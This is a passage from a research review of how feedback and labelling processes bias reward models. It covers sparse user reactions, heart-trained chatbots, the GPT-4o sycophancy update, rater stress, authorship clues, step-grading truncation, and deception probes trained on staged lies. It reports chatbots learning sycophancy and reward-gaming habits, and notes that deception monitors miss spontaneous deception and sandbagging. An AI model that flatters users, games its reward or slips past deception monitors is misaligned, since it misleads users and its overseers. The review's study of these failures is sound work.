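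The listeners were volunteers, and the songs were picked at random from a set in which every song already had at least 500 ratings. The results are therefore weaker evidence about obscure songs and about listeners who never rate anything. Marlin and colleagues caution that the gap between the two sets of ratings doesn't by itself prove that ratings were missing not at random, since a richer model might explain it from observed data. They base their case partly on the survey, in which 65% of users said their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it.

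### How often users react, and who does

Reactions to AI assistants are rarer than song ratings. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, counted the hearts users put on messages from Meta's AI chatbot. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied about 36,000 turns from 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks. They counted clicks on the thumb buttons and had a language model look for praise or frustration in what developers typed next. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also looked for feedback in the wording of users' messages. Feedback is far more common when researchers ask for it, as in the trial of a genetics assistant described in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026).

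| Kind of feedback | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Heart on a chatbot message | about 0.1% of messages | Han and colleagues |
| Thumb up or down on a coding answer | about 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations | Nam and colleagues |
| Positive feedback in a user's message | 1.25% of user messages | *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* |
| Praise or frustration in a developer's message | about 8% of turns | Nam and colleagues |
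| Feedback that researchers requested | 96 submissions for 111 conversations (86.5%) | *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* |

The last figure is a conservative estimate, because participants gave feedback once per completed analysis, and an analysis could take several conversations. It comes from a small trial with willing participants, so a public product is unlikely to match it. But it suggests that rates are low elsewhere because users are left to decide whether to give feedback, and most have no reason to interrupt their work.

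In the running example, the error was 80% of the gap between rated and unrated answers. When users react to 0.6% of answers, the error is 99.4% of the gap.

The direction of the error depends on the kind of feedback. In the messages that Google's developers typed, frustration was about seven times as common as praise. A developer with broken code has to write again, while a satisfied one can close the window. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* gives the same reason for the rarity of positive feedback. Frustrated conversations were also longer, at about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive and 4 for neutral ones. By contrast, Han and colleagues found that people often use hearts to end a conversation warmly, and that hearts cluster in emotional bonding with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing. An operator could therefore conclude that users are mostly annoyed or mostly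 delighted, depending on which record it reads.

There is much less evidence about who reacts. The thumb ratings in Google's data came from about 120 conversations, so at least two thirds of the 372 developers, all of whom had made more than ten requests, never gave one in nine weeks. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when they looked for trends in feedback from users of Anthropic's assistant, Claude. Between late 2024 and late 2025, a growing share of the conversations with feedback showed signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs or take over their decisions. The researchers couldn't tell whether the assistant had changed, users had come to trust it more, or different people had started giving feedback.

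### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Han and colleagues tested the effect of training on such reactions. They collected a million chatbot messages, labeled each one 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't, and trained a classifier to predict the label. Because hearts are rare, they raised the share of messages with hearts in the training data to 10%.

This procedure treats silence as a negative label. What the classifier estimates is a product:

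P(heart) = P(reaction) × P(heart | reaction).

The first factor is the propensity, the chance that a user gives feedback at all, and the second may reflect quality. A message can therefore score well because it is good or because it comes at a moment when people tend to react. Methods such as ImplicitRM and CausalRM are meant to separate these two effects.

Hearts carry some information about satisfaction. A ten-point higher share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds that a user would still be using the chatbot in their second week, after adjusting for first-day use. The classifier also predicted reactions well. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta hadn't trained for hearts, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. But it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it penalised justified refusals, which users seldom reward.

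The researchers then trained three chatbots on a mixture of helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, giving hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They randomly assigned users to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
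| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, and the chatbot learned to say it more often. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, even when a user had typed something unclear and a question might have helped.

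But extra farewells can't explain most of the 28% increase in the heart rate. If responses containing "bye" remained twice as likely to get a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would lift the overall heart rate by only about 2%. Han and colleagues attribute the change mainly to a more cheerful tone, and the heart rate rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Users may really have preferred that tone. The goodbyes are a clearer example of learning from the recording process, because a heart given at the end of a chat partly reflects the fact that the chat is ending.

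### Four faults in CharacterFlywheel

Meta had similar problems in a much longer project. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Versions 1 to 7 came before the public launch in July 2024, and versions 8 to 15 followed by April 2025. For each new version, the team gathered recent conversations, asked trained annotators to compare possible replies, trained reward models on the comparisons, and used those models to train the chatbot. They then tested it on randomly chosen users for a week.

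The team aimed to increase engagement, which it measured in two ways. Breadth is roughly how regularly people used the product. Depth is how much people used it, excluding those who never did, so it can rise when casual users leave. Seven of the eight versions released after launch improved on the one before, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

The main reward came from annotators' comparisons. The team also trained classifiers to predict whether, after a reply, a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, add a heart, click thumbs-up, click thumbs-down or write feedback. In a small study, the classifiers for continuing and for thumbs-up largely agreed with the annotator-trained reward model about which versions were better. Nie and colleagues still concluded that such classifiers were unsuitable as a direct reward, for four reasons.

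One problem is delayed feedback. Users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and click it when the concrete answer arrives, so the classifier favours wordy answers over questions. In the running example, suppose 400 of the 1,000 answers were clarifying questions, which got 9 thumbs-up and 1 thumbs-down, and the other 600 were final answers, which got 151 and 39. Among rated replies, 90% of the questions got a thumbs-up, compared with 79% of the final answers. But a classifier that counts silence as zero gives a question a 2.3% chance of a thumbs-up and a final answer a 25% chance, so training on that score would teach the assistant to stop asking clarifying questions.

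Thumbs-up also cluster at the end of conversations, where thanks and flattery are common. Nie and colleagues believe this encourages sycophancy, a tendency to please users at the expense of honesty.

The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A classifier can therefore predict reactions fairly well from the kind of conversation alone. This shortcut does no harm when training compares replies to a single prompt, since they all get the same bonus for the kind of conversation. It matters when a developer keeps every reply above a fixed score, because the training set then fills with the kinds of conversation that get more positive reactions. It also matters if a reply can change the kind of conversation, for example by turning a factual chat into a flirtation.

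Earlier turns in the conversation also affect the rating. A user who is already pleased may click thumbs-up on a mediocre reply, so the classifier learns to infer the user's mood from the preceding messages.

Nie and colleagues report these four faults as observations and give no figures, so a reader can't tell how large each one was. Han and colleagues' experiment supports the first two, since it found a drop in follow-up questions and a doubled chance of a heart for farewells, although it studied hearts on a different chatbot. *CharacterFlywheel* does contain two related measurements. When the team used the annotator-trained reward model to find prompts with low average scores, role-play and romantic prompts turned up four times too often, partly because longer conversations got lower scores. In another experiment, the team hid all emojis from the reward model, but the chatbot's average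 use of them still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per reply over 120 training steps. The chatbot was copying the style of earlier turns, so correcting the reward alone didn't remove the habit.

### The failure of version 12

Version 12 is the best-documented failure in the project. Before each release, the team had reward models compare the new version's replies with the old version's and counted how often the new one won. Successful versions usually won 50% to 65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% according to the reward model for user traffic, but 43.7% according to the one for internal traffic. In the test with real users, breadth rose by 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%.

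Nie and colleagues blame overfitting. They say training pushed the chatbot towards replies unlike those the reward model was trained on, so its scores for them were unreliable. They don't attribute the failure to the classifiers of user reactions, and they report no experiment that isolates the classifiers' effect. But they do cite version 12, along with the four faults, as a reason to use the classifiers only as an extra score when choosing among candidate replies. The 70.7% is therefore good evidence that engagement can fall even when reward is high, but weak evidence about thumbs-up data in particular.

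Emoji use also peaked around versions 11 and 12, but it can't be the whole explanation, since version 11 raised depth by 18.2%. The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models, as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within that limit and engagement grew again, but a threshold based on one failure is only a rough guide. Engagement is also a record of behaviour, and people can spend longer with a chatbot without being better off.

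### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025. On the 24th it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and within days it was clear that the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the 27th and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

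OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* initially attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives more detail. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

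Suppose, for example, that the main reward puts an honest answer 1 point ahead of a flattering one, and the thumbs reward puts the flattering answer 2 points ahead. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.2, the honest answer leads by 0.4. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, so training now pushes the model toward flattery even though neither reward has changed.

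OpenAI calls this an early assessment and says each change may have played a part. It published no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy that reward caused.

The tests before release had similar weaknesses. OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Tests with a small group of users also gave favourable results, but they relied on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they shared part of their recording process with the training signal. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users seemed to like it, a decision it has since called wrong.

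Nie and colleagues link the episode to thumbs-up clustering at friendly endings. OpenAI's two posts don't mention when users click, and their explanation doesn't require selective feedback. If people enjoy flattery, a flattering answer can score higher even when every user rates every answer, which leaves a gap between the recorded label Y and the true quality Y*. Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in feedback on Claude. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions had thumbs-up rates above the baseline. Those users may have liked the answers, or pleased users may have been more likely to rate them. Asking a random sample of users for ratings would help separate these explanations, but it wouldn't show whether an answer that people liked was good for them.

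### A hypothesis about raters under stress

Paid raters usually have to judge every comparison they receive, so they are less free than users to stay silent. Their labels may still depend on their working conditions. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that raters under sustained stress begin to prefer different answers, and that reward models then learn this preference. The evidence that such work causes psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where people read or watch disturbing material for hours. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say there is no direct evidence that strain has changed the preference labels behind any particular model.

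Their model of the effect is simple. If a share f of judgments comes from raters in an altered state, and that state raises the chance of choosing one kind of answer by δ, the overall chance becomes

p = p₀ + f × δ.

Suppose two answers would otherwise split the votes evenly, a fifth of the judgments come from stressed raters, and stress moves those raters' choices by 15 percentage points toward one answer. That answer then wins 53% of the time, which gives it a reward lead of 0.12 points under the Bradley–Terry formula. Training a language model on that reward multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The odds rise by 13% with λ = 1 and more than triple with λ = 0.1. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured the share of judgments that come from stressed raters or how far stress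 moves their choices.

More labels wouldn't remove such a shift, and shared working conditions make it harder to detect. Suppose 1,000 raters work in teams of 200, and judgments within a team have a correlation of 0.1. Their votes then provide only as much information as votes from about 48 independent raters. The standard error of a 50% vote share rises from 1.6 to about 7 percentage points, so a 3-point shift would be hard to distinguish from sampling error.

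Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect stressed raters to favour answers that comfort immediately, validate without conditions and put off practical advice. They make five predictions:

- Raters' preference for such answers grows with their exposure to distressing content.
- Models trained on the affected labels show this style mainly when users are distressed or lonely, and much less on neutral questions.
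- Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on distressing topics.
- Affected models offer more validation for each suggestion or referral.
- On borderline safety questions, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, affected models lean towards emotional support over a standard refusal.

Only a company with records of individual raters can test the exposure prediction. Outsiders can examine models' answers, and the paper proposes an audit for this. It would use 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and collect at least five answers per prompt from each model. A planned pilot would use three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available model. Before using any measure, the researchers would check that it agrees with independent human judgments. They would then test whether models differ in how much this style increases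 from neutral to distressing prompts. A difference would count only if it exceeded 0.3 standard deviations and was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

A positive result in the pilot would show only that the measures can detect such a style, not that stress causes it. GPT-4o, rather than a human, rated the new comparisons used in Tulu's preference training, and the three stages also differ in their data and training methods.

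A controlled experiment would be more convincing. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest comparing raters' choices under neutral and stressful conditions, which would need ethical review. Companies could also check whether their existing labels change over a working session or after a run of disturbing prompts. Fatigue could produce a similar drift, so an analyst would need to know the raters' hours and breaks as well as the content they saw. Labels that stayed stable after adjustment for topic, model version and changes in the rating instructions would count against the hypothesis.

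## Traces of how comparisons and step labels were made

A reward model can learn the wrong thing even when raters judge every comparison correctly, because the developer decided which answers they would compare. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They labelled every pair of movements using a formula for the true reward, so human taste and fatigue did not affect the labels.

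In one task, a robot arm fed a patient with a spoon, and nearly all the sample movements approached the mouth from the front. A reward model trained on 52,326 pairs of movements picked the better one in 97.6% of test pairs. But it had learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance, so a spoon behind the patient's head scored better than one at the mouth. A robot trained on this reward succeeded in 60% of attempts, while one trained on the true reward succeeded in 99%.

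In the earlier notation, V includes a rater's haste and the order of answers on the screen. It also includes how a developer builds training examples, which covers which models wrote the answers, how the developer obtained the bad ones, and where a grader stopped.

### Length, lists and jargon

In *Loose lips sink ships*, an early warning about language models, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) scored 4,000 answers with a reward model trained on human preferences and found that scores rose strongly with length. This could happen because raters simply like long answers, because longer answers are usually better, or because the training pairs happened to set long good answers against short bad ones. A reward model will learn to favour length in each case, but only the third is a trace of how the data was built.

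Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, offer the best evidence for telling these explanations apart. They studied five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the data used to train four reward models. When only one answer in a pair had a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

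The researchers then made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. For example, a language model rewrote an answer to add jargon, then rewrote the result to remove it. The two rewrites formed the pair, so neither stood out as the edited one. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote counted as the human preference.

The reward models preferred the list in 89.5% of the edited pairs and the longer answer in 60.1%. The first figure isn't comparable to the annotators' 65.5%, so the gap between them doesn't show that the models exaggerated the annotators' preference. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 65.5% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of 0.64 points. A reward model has no random element, so if two answers are otherwise equal, any lead for the list, however small, makes it win every time. The useful comparison is with people's votes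 on the same edited pairs.

When two responses had the same content but only one used a list, the reward models and the human majority disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. People mostly prefer the version with the list, so the reward models had largely learned a real human preference. That preference may still be a poor measure of quality, but collecting different pairs from the same raters wouldn't remove it.

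Jargon gave a different result. The models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the edited pairs, and people liked jargon less in those pairs than annotators had in the training data. One likely reason is that jargon in ordinary answers often accompanies something people value, such as expert knowledge, and a reward model can't separate the effects of the two. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that people may notice jargon more when nothing else differs.

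The models' preference on vagueness is harder to explain. The models again disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, but people judged vague answers about the same way in the training data and the edited pairs. A simple imbalance in the training pairs therefore doesn't seem to account for the preference.

Across the five features, the correlation with preference averaged +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. The people who judged the edited pairs were not the original annotators, so some of this gap may reflect a difference between the two groups. But *WorldPM* (2025), a study of preference models at different scales, found a similar gap on ordinary data, where the models' predictions correlated with style more strongly than human choices did. The models' correlation with style tended to fall as they grew and trained on more data, so some of the gap may be limited to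 small or briefly trained models.

### Recognising who wrote an answer

Edited pairs can show that a reward model's preference isn't the raters' own, but they can't show how the association got into the training data. One possible source is authorship. If some models win more comparisons than others, a reward model can do well by recognising those models' writing.

*Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found such traces in a dataset meant to test whether AI systems understand emotion in video. Annotators read two descriptions of a clip, each written by a different AI model, and chose the more accurate one. The seven models' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%. A simple classifier that looked only at the words in a description identified which model had written it 99.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing.

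The dataset had 1,625 comparisons, excluding ties. A rule that always picked the author with the better record matched the annotator's choice in 66% of them. A small statistical model given only the lengths and authors of the descriptions scored 65.8 on a measure similar to percentage accuracy. A much larger model given the video, sound and text scored 66.8.

On the 552 pairs where the annotator had chosen the author with the worse record, the trained judges chose the author with the better record 63% to 80% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an author's record partly reflects how good its descriptions are. Each pair also had only one annotator, so some of the 552 choices were probably mistakes that a perfect judge would also have contradicted.

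On pairs of similar length, a judge that saw only the text scored 65.6, and one that also had the video and sound scored 65.3. Checking a description requires the video, so the judges must have reached these scores some other way. They may not have learned to do this from the dataset, though. A model that had never seen its labels matched them on 64% of the 552 pairs, so it already shared much of the annotators' taste in style.

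Some developers label comparisons solely by which model wrote each answer. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposed a cheap way to make preference data, in which a larger and a smaller model answer the same prompt and the larger model's answer is labeled as better. This avoids paying a judge, but every consistent difference between the two models' answers then helps to predict the label.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out by how much. Suppose a habit such as using bold type appears in a share p₁ of the larger model's answers and a share p₂ of the smaller model's, independently for each prompt. Someone who knows only which answers contain bold type can guess the label with accuracy

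½ + ½ × |p₁ − p₂|.

For example, suppose the shares are 80% and 30%. In 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs, only the preferred answer has bold type. In another 38%, both answers or neither have it, and a guess is right half the time, which adds 19%. The total accuracy is 75%, which matches the formula. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this figure.

The problem may also not show up in a dataset's averages. If the larger model uses more bold type in mathematics and the smaller one uses more in code, the overall shares may be equal. A trained model can still learn a different rule for each subject, because the prompt indicates which one applies.

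Curci and colleagues started with an existing dataset in which an AI judge had ranked answers from many models. They compared it with new versions in which a fixed pair of models answered the same prompts.

| Source of the preferred and rejected answers | Preferred answer is longer | Median difference in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by an AI judge | 55% | 64 |
| Qwen3, 4B and 0.6B | 82% | 510 |
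| Gemma 2, 27B and 9B | 87% | 723 |
| OLMo 2, 7B and 1B | 48% | 0 |
| OLMo 2, 32B and 1B | 44% | −8 |

In the weak-model data of *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, the rejected answers were generally longer, perhaps because very small models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. The same labelling rule can therefore favour long answers, short answers or neither, depending on which two models write them. No rater was involved, so a rater's taste can't explain these differences in length.

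Making the answers equal in length doesn't remove the trace either. A simple classifier that used 11 formatting features and ignored length separated preferred from rejected answers to school mathematics problems with an AUROC of 0.83 for one pair of models and 1.00 for another.

The researchers then used each dataset for direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The judge-ranked data raised a small OLMo model's average benchmark score by 4.8 points, while the fixed pairs lowered it by 0.1 on average. But the number of authors isn't the only difference between the two kinds of data, because a judge, unlike a fixed rule, can rank the smaller model's answer higher when it is better.

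To isolate the effect of variety, the researchers drew answers from nine models and ranked them by the models' benchmark scores, still without a judge. The average gain was larger than with fixed pairs for three of the four models they trained, rising from 0.8 to 2.0 points for one of them. All the gains were still well below those from the judge-ranked data, so recognisable authorship probably explains only part of the failure.

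*Preference Leakage* (2025) found that AI judges favour models trained on the judges' own output. Its score for this favouritism averaged 23.6% when one model both wrote the training data and acted as judge, 8.9% when the writer and judge were different models from the same series, and 2.8% when they came from different series in the same family.

Reward models show a milder form of this. According to *RewardBench 2* (2025), they rank answers from the language model they were built on slightly higher than other reward models do. Reward models trained on preference data from the Tulu project also favoured Tulu models' answers more than reward models trained on another dataset did.

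### Bad answers made by inserting errors

A developer who needs many bad answers can make them by adding errors to good ones. The labels are certain because the developer put the errors there. But the bad answer is also the only one in each pair that has been edited, and an edit may be easier to spot than an error.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Devil Is in the Details*, using reward models that judge answers to questions about pictures. One of their three datasets, POVID, contains rejected answers made by inserting false details into correct ones. For each dataset, they trained an ordinary reward model and one that was never given the pictures.

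| Dataset | Accuracy with pictures | Accuracy without pictures in training or testing |
|---|---|---|
| POVID | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 85.4% |
| RLHF-V | 87.0% | 85.5% |

The text-only model almost never failed on POVID, even though it couldn't see whether a picture contained, for example, a red car. Li and colleagues found that the details inserted into the bad answers often had nothing to do with the question, which the model could use to identify those answers. Length was another possible clue, since the preferred answer was the longer one in only 31.5% of POVID pairs. But when the researchers balanced the lengths, the text-only models' accuracy fell only slightly.

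A reward model trained with pictures may still not use them. The model trained on POVID with pictures scored 98.8% even when the researchers removed them at test time. On data from another source, its accuracy fell as low as 47.8%, slightly below chance. A developer who tested it only on held-out POVID pairs would have missed this failure, because the model appeared perfect on them.

Inserted errors aren't the only source of such clues, since the text-only models for the other two datasets also came within two percentage points of the ordinary ones. But the POVID model generalised worst. Across all the tests on unfamiliar data, the ordinary models were on average 39.5 percentage points less accurate on pairs that the text-only model got wrong than on pairs it got right. Some of the pairs it got wrong may have been harder for any model, so this gap probably overstates the effect of the textual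 clues.

Some attempts to correct reward models also use inserted errors. Bharadwaj and colleagues propose correcting for jargon and vagueness by adding pairs in which the rejected answer is always one that a machine has rewritten. A reward model could therefore learn to recognise the rewriting as well as the jargon or vagueness.

### Grading that stops at the first wrong step

Step-level reward models learn from solutions that someone has graded line by line. The best-known such dataset is PRM800K, which contains graded solutions to mathematics problems. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) write in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that a model trained on such data usually learns the position of the first wrong step in each solution. They ignore the steps after it, because it is no longer clear what "correct" means. A line of algebra may follow from the line before and still be useless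 because that line was wrong.

Let cₜ = 1 if step t is correct and Rₜ = 1 if it has a usable label. The first step always has one, and after that

Rₜ₊₁ = Rₜ × cₜ.

A label on step 5 therefore exists only if steps 1 to 4 were all correct. This is informative truncation: the record of a solution ends at a point that depends on how the solution was going. If the first error is at step j, the solution contributes

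log P(step j is wrong | text up to j) + Σ log P(step t is correct | text up to t)

to the log-likelihood, where the sum runs over the steps before j. An eight-step solution with its first error at step 4 thus supplies three positive labels, one negative label and four steps with no label.

Truncation doesn't distort a model's estimate of whether a step is correct when everything before it was correct. Whether step t gets a label depends only on earlier labels, which are on record, so the absent labels are missing at random in Rubin's terms. But steps that come after an error never get a label, which violates positivity, so a model's scores for them are guesses based on steps with no earlier error.

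How much this matters depends on how developers combine the step scores. A common method gives a solution the score of its lowest-scoring step. If the model scores the first error low, later scores can't raise the solution's score. But if it misses the first error, only a low score on a later step can flag the solution, and the model wasn't trained on steps that follow an error. ProcessBench, a standard test, also marks only the first wrong step, so it can't measure how well a model judges later steps.

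#### Too many correct steps

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) found that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are labelled correct, but only 14.2% of whole solutions are. The paper argues that this imbalance makes reward models give scores that are too high, and proposes a training method called PRISM to counter it.

The two percentages could differ this much without truncation. If every step has a 27% chance of being wrong, about 15% of six-step solutions will contain no error, which is close to the real figure. Agrawal and colleagues similarly explain that one wrong step makes a whole solution wrong, even if many of its other steps are correct. They add that correct material is easier to collect.

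Truncation could still raise or lower the share of correct labels. If a ten-step solution has its first error at step 6, a grader who stops there records five correct steps and one wrong one, or 83% correct. If the grader continued and marked every later step wrong because it built on the error, the share would be 50%. If the grader accepted each later step that followed from the line before, it could be 90%. Without a rule for grading the later steps, we can't tell which way truncation skews the labels.

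A skew towards correct labels can make a model accept wrong steps. A model trained on data with 73% correct steps starts from odds of about 2.7 to 1 that a step is correct. If the content of a step doubles the odds of an error, the odds that it is correct are still about 1.4 to 1, or 58%, so the step passes a 50% threshold. This is reasonable on data like the training set, but the model will accept many wrong steps where errors are more common.

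The results of existing models on PRMBench, another test of step grading, fit this account only partly.

| Model | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 96% | 21% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95% | 31% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 58% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52% | 74% |

Three of the four dedicated step-level models accept correct steps much more reliably than they reject wrong ones. The fourth, GenPRM-7B, does the opposite. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, also accepted 42% of the wrong steps. Some errors are hard to see, and a model can miss them without having learned anything from skewed labels.

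False positives are costly when a developer generates many solutions and keeps one that the reward model accepts. If a share p of solutions is correct, and the reward model accepts every correct solution and a share α of wrong ones, the chance of ending up with a correct solution can't exceed

p / (p + (1 − p) × α),

however many solutions the developer generates. With p = 30% and α = 20%, the limit is 68%. Wrongly rejecting correct solutions imposes no such limit, because the developer can generate more.

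PRISM trains the model to score a correct step above a wrong one that follows the same text. Some of the wrong steps are later steps from the same solution, moved to where they don't yet belong. On PRMBench, this reduced the share of wrong steps accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%. Adding the moved steps increased the number of training pairs from about 26,000 to roughly 220,000, so most of the wrong steps are manufactured. Agrawal and colleagues avoided artificial errors because a model might learn to spot them, as happened with POVID. A step that arrives too early may also have a giveaway, such as a number that nothing before it introduced.

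#### Longer steps, higher scores

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *CoLD* that step-level reward models also favour length. They lengthened steps by repeating text or by instructing a language model to reword them at greater length without changing the meaning. The longer versions consistently scored higher. The paper plots scores against length but doesn't summarise the difference as one number.

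Only the long version in this experiment had passed through a language model, so the reward model may partly have been rewarding that model's wording. The double rewriting in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* avoids this problem. A wordier version may also spell out reasoning that the original left implicit.

The preference seems to do harm in practice. When Zheng and colleagues corrected for it and used the reward model to choose among 16 solutions to each problem, average accuracy on two mathematics tests rose from 57.9% to 61.5%, and the chosen solutions were 41% shorter. A simple length penalty raised accuracy to only 58.2%, so the improvement didn't come from brevity alone.

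Truncation determines which steps have labels, not how long they are, so it can't directly explain a preference for long steps. It might contribute indirectly, because late steps are labeled only in solutions that had gone well up to that point. If late steps also tend to be longer, length will correlate with correctness in the data. The paper mentions a simpler possibility, that very short steps often don't contain a valid argument. Length would then be a real but imperfect sign of quality, and the reward model would be relying on it too heavily.

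Data without truncation would help decide between these explanations. Math-Shepherd's labels, for example, don't stop at an error, because it labels each step automatically by checking whether that step can lead to the right final answer. The correction made the solutions chosen by a Math-Shepherd model about a fifth shorter, but the correction includes a length penalty that would shorten almost any model's choices. A better test would lengthen the same steps for models trained on each kind of label and compare how much their scores rise.

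### Monitors trained on staged behaviour

Some safety monitors, called probes, are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. Training a probe for deception requires examples of a model deceiving someone. Natural examples are scarce, so researchers stage them by telling a model to lie, giving it a dishonest role, or asking another model to write the conversations. The label often records the instruction the model was given, so the probe can learn to detect the effects of being told to lie rather than deception.

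*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. One set of scenarios instructed the model to deceive or be honest, and the other gave it only an incentive to deceive. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) trained probes on role-played deception in a smaller Llama model and tested them on two datasets about insider trading and one about sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly.

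*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) covers other targets, including whether a reply does what the user asked. The probes for that target learned from up to 590 conversations that language models wrote from a general description of the task.

| Staged training data | Test data | AUROC | AUROC when trained on data like the test data |
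|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | Deception without instructions | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Role-played deception | Insider trading, report | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Role-played deception | Insider trading, confirmation | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Role-played deception | Sandbagging | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Machine-written conversations | Whether replies follow instructions | 0.71 | 0.98 |

Probes learn something from staged examples that carries over, since every figure in the third column is better than guessing. But how much their performance drops varies widely, and their performance on more staged examples doesn't predict the drop. Luikham's probes separated instructed deception from instructed honesty perfectly, much as the POVID model did with its own kind of error.

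The loss was far greater when the probes had to tell different kinds of deception apart. Probes trained on instructed examples correctly classified 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, compared with 93% and 77% for probes trained on spontaneous examples. The probes trained on spontaneous deception also separated instructed lies from honest answers with 98% accuracy. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler signs, so a probe that can detect them can also detect the obvious ones. Another explanation is that an AI judge labelled the spontaneous examples by what the model actually said, so learning the features of a particular instruction would have helped the probe less.

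Yoo and Skapars largely ruled out another explanation for a poor result on new data, that the information isn't there to find. They used some of the test data to select 8 to 15 directions in the model's internal activity, then trained a probe on role-played examples using only those directions. Its AUROC was about 0.93 on insider-trading reports and 0.83 on sandbagging, close to the scores of probes trained on those datasets. Useful signals were therefore available to the ordinary probe, but it relied on others that worked only for role-play. Many of the directions it relied on most seemed to represent surface features of the role-play scenarios, according to a language model's descriptions of them.

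The wording of the instruction also makes a large difference. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, attribute 70.6% of the variation in their probes' performance to the choice of prompt. They also report false alarms on honest replies. In their view, however, deception is several different things, so a probe may fail on a new kind because its training data never included it.

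Checkervarty's results support this explanation for instruction-following. The test data contained six kinds of failure, such as refusing without reason or contradicting a document that the user supplied, and training a probe on one kind did relatively little to help it recognize the others. Much of the gap between 0.71 and 0.98 may therefore come from a violation of positivity, because the writing models never produced some kinds of failure from the general description.

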